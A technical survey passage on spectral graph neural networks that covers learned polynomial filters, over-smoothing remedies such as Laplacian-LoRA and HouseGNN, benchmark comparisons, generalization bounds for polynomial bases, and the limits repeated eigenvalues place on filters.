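From about 2021, researchers let the training data choose the response. The GPR-GNN of Chien and colleagues replaces PageRank's fixed weights with learned ones, so that its response is

γ_0 + γ_1(1 − λ̃) + … + γ_K(1 − λ̃)^K.

Since the weights can be negative, this covers high-pass filters too. With γ_0 = 1 and γ_1 = −1, for example, the response is λ̃ itself. BernNet, from He and colleagues, builds its response from Bernstein polynomials, which for degree 2 are

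(1 − λ/2)², 2(λ/2)(1 − λ/2) and (λ/2)².

Each degree-2 Bernstein polynomial is largest in a different part of the spectrum, so the learned coefficients are easy to interpret. Used alone, the first gives two steps of the lazy average and the last gives a high-pass filter. Hossen and Sahoo (2026) describe later methods in *Hierarchical Multi-Scale Graph Neural Networks*. JacobiConv uses Jacobi polynomials, ChebNetII returns to Chebyshev polynomials but fits them by interpolation to curb overfitting, and OptBasisGNN uses polynomials orthogonal on the given graph to speed up training.

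FAGCN took another route to high frequencies. *Full-Spectrum Graph Neural Networks* (2026) cites it as an example of spectral methods that go beyond low-pass smoothing to handle heterophilous graphs. FAGCN gives each edge a learned coefficient between −1 and 1, so a node can subtract a neighbour's features as well as add them. If every edge had the same coefficient c, the response would be

ε + c(1 − λ),

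where ε is the weight of the node's own features. Positive c gives a low-pass filter, and negative c emphasises differences.

Negative edges cause a problem in deeper networks that Hossen and Sahoo call sign cancellation. Two negative edges in a row multiply to a positive one. With two classes this is correct, because two changes of class lead back to the original class. With three or more classes the nodes at the two ends may still differ, yet the network pulls them together. Hossen and Sahoo's network recomputes the signs at every layer to reduce the effect.

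Chanpuriya and Musco's adaptive version of SGC learns a filter without any hidden layers. For each feature x, it uses least squares to find the combination of x, Sx, S²x, …, S^K x that best reproduces x, with a penalty on the coefficient of x itself. A logistic regression then classifies the nodes from the filtered features. Because the coefficients can be negative, the method handles both graphs where neighbours tend to share a class and graphs where they tend to differ. In the block model with p ≠ q, it preserves the class means and reduces the noise variance to 2σ²/n.

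They compared it with nine deep methods on ten datasets. SGC was competitive on the five homophilous datasets but not on the five heterophilous ones, which were two networks of Wikipedia pages, two university websites and a network of actors. The adaptive version reached at least 90% of the best method's accuracy on all ten. GPR-GNN clearly beat the adaptive version only on Pubmed, Actor, Texas and Cornell. These were also the only datasets where a multi-layer perceptron, which ignores the graph, beat logistic regression, so GPR-GNN's advantage there probably came from nonlinear processing of the features and not from a better filter.

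### Recent changes to propagation

Two proposals from 2026 aim directly at the decay of components. Alisetti (2026), in *Laplacian-LoRA*, borrows from a technique for adapting large language models, which leaves a trained matrix fixed and trains a small correction to it. Here the fixed matrix is the GCN's propagation matrix, and the corrected response is

(1 − λ)(2 − αθ(λ)),

where θ is a learned function with values between 0 and 1, and α grows with the layer's position. On Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and two co-authorship networks, the corrected networks matched plain GCNs up to four layers and were more accurate at 8 to 16. At 32 layers both got worse. Alisetti accordingly speaks of delaying over-smoothing, by up to a factor of two in depth.

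The formula does not match the paper's description, which requires the response to stay below 1 for every positive frequency. Near frequency 0 the response is about 2 − αθ, which is above 1 whenever αθ is below 1. The paper also describes the early layers as closest to a standard GCN, but α is smallest in those layers, so the extra factor is almost 2. If θ were constant, the correction would multiply all frequencies by the same number and would not change their relative decay.

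The gain may have a simpler cause. Multiplying the features by a number between 1 and 2 at each layer offsets the shrinkage from Glorot weights and ReLU, which scale the features by 0.71. Alisetti measured over-smoothing by the variance of the node features, which rises with their size, so the experiments don't distinguish slower smoothing from milder norm collapse.

Karol's HouseGNN gives up filtering the features altogether. Each node averages its neighbourhood as usual, but uses the result only to choose a direction. With u the unit vector in this direction (after a learned rotation), the node's own features h become

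h − 2u(uᵀh).

This is a Householder reflection, which flips the part of h along u and leaves the rest unchanged. The GroupSort nonlinearity then sorts the numbers within each pair. Neither operation changes the length of h, so two nodes whose vectors start with different lengths can never become identical. The eigenvalues of the averaging matrix affect the choice of direction, but they no longer multiply the features layer after layer. Because each node has its own reflection, the layer has no frequency response.

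Karol's comparison takes the results for the other models from an earlier paper by Wang and colleagues. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Model | Cora, 2 layers | Cora, 16 | Cora, 64 | Pubmed, 2 layers | Pubmed, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 78.5 | 23.5 | 30.6 | 76.4 | 39.9 |
| Plain residual | 80.7 | 40.9 | 27.9 | 76.4 | 39.9 |
| BatchNorm | 78.1 | 70.8 | 35.3 | 75.5 | 69.3 |
| PairNorm | 79.0 | 63.0 | 44.0 | 75.7 | 71.2 |
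| HouseGNN | 75.5 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 71.1 | 77.0 |

The plain residual network had already failed on Cora at 16 layers. At that depth, its linear response smooths about as much as eight plain averaging steps, which do little damage on Cora, so the weights or their training must be responsible. BatchNorm also did much worse here than in the 20-layer networks of Scholkemper and colleagues, which were trained with five-fold cross-validation and so had many more labelled papers.

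HouseGNN is stable up to 64 layers, but at 128 layers its accuracy on Cora falls to 6.4%. Its features do not collapse at that depth; their effective rank is still 54 and their Dirichlet energy is high. Replacing GroupSort with ReLU raises the accuracy to 71.9% while lowering the effective rank to 25. A deep graph network can therefore fail even when its features remain varied.

### Does the choice of polynomial matter?

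The polynomial basis affects how a network learns but not which filters it can represent. Martirosyan, Malitesta and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis*, study its effect on the generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on test nodes and on training nodes. Their bound on this gap contains, for each frequency, the strength of the input there times the sum of the squared basis polynomials,

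P_0(x)² + P_1(x)² + … + P_K(x)², with x = 1 − λ.

For the plain powers 1, x, …, x¹⁰, this sum is 11 at both ends of the spectrum and 1 in the middle. For Chebyshev polynomials up to the same degree, it is 11 at the ends and 6 in the middle. In a linear network with L layers, the bound raises the sum to the power L, so with three layers the ends count 1,331 times as much as the middle for plain powers and about six times as much for Chebyshev polynomials. Martirosyan and colleagues suggest that this concentration on the ends may be one cause of over-smoothing. This is a conjecture, because a bound on what a network could fit does not determine which filter training will find.

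They tested single-layer filters with ten labelled nodes per class, and added a penalty on the amount of signal the filter passes. Chebyshev was the only basis for which the penalty raised accuracy on all four datasets. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.2% on Squirrel, the only statistically significant gain, and from 77.6% to 78.2% on Cora. With plain powers, the penalty lowered accuracy on Cora by three points. Without the penalty, the bases differed by less than two points on Cora, where Chebyshev was the least accurate.

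### How well simple models do

Differences of this size are typical. In Karol's results, HouseGNN with 64 layers still scores below a two-layer GCN on Cora, and its best reported result on Texas is 64.9%, compared with 66.2% for a two-layer GCN. Hossen and Sahoo report improvements of up to 3% over other spectral networks on node classification. Jiang and colleagues count the GCN among the strong baselines, citing Luo and colleagues (2024).

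Navuluru and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Hariri and colleagues that properly conditioned Chebyshev filters, essentially the ChebNet of 2016, are competitive on long-range tasks. These tasks, which depend on information from distant nodes, motivated graph transformers, which let every node attend to every other.

### Components that share an eigenvalue

A filter g(L) multiplies all eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue λ by the same number, g(λ), whatever the choice of g. On a ring of 20 nodes, a sine wave and a cosine wave of the same wavelength have the same eigenvalue, since one is a shifted copy of the other. So no filter can keep the sine wave and remove the cosine wave, even if the sine wave separates the classes and the cosine wave is noise.

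The positive result by Wang and Zhang depends on this. Their linear network computes g(L)XW. To produce a given target signal as its single output, choose the weights so that the column XW contains some of every eigenvector, and then set

g(λ_i) = (the amount of u_i in the target) / (the amount of u_i in XW).

This recipe can fail in three ways. If a frequency is missing from the features, the division fails. If two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, they may need different values of g at that eigenvalue. If there are two outputs, such as one for each of two classes, each may need its own g, but the network has only one.

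Sources disagree about how often eigenvalues repeat. *Improving Expressive Power of Spectral Graph Neural Networks with Eigenvalue Correction* (2024) proves that a graph with k distinct eigenvalues allows at most k different filter coefficients, and describes repeated eigenvalues as common in real graphs. *Label Deconvolution for Node Representation Learning on Large-scale Attributed Graphs* (2023) reports that fewer than 1% of eigenvalues are repeated in ten benchmark datasets, and treats the condition that eigenvalues be distinct as largely satisfied.

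Both can be right, because the 1% is a share of the distinct eigenvalues, where a value that occurs hundreds of times counts once. In the star with 19 leaves, only one of the three distinct eigenvalues repeats, but 18 of the 20 components share it. On Cora, every filter treats the 78 signals at frequency 0 alike.

The 2024 paper recommends reducing the number of repeated eigenvalues. But separating them artificially makes the output depend on which eigenvectors the software returns, because the choice of eigenvectors within a shared eigenspace is arbitrary and each now gets a different factor. Networks that use the eigenvectors themselves can avoid this by working only with quantities that are the same for every choice. Navuluru and colleagues list networks of this type as strictly better than message passing at telling graphs apart, though the computation these networks need grows with the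 square of the number of nodes.
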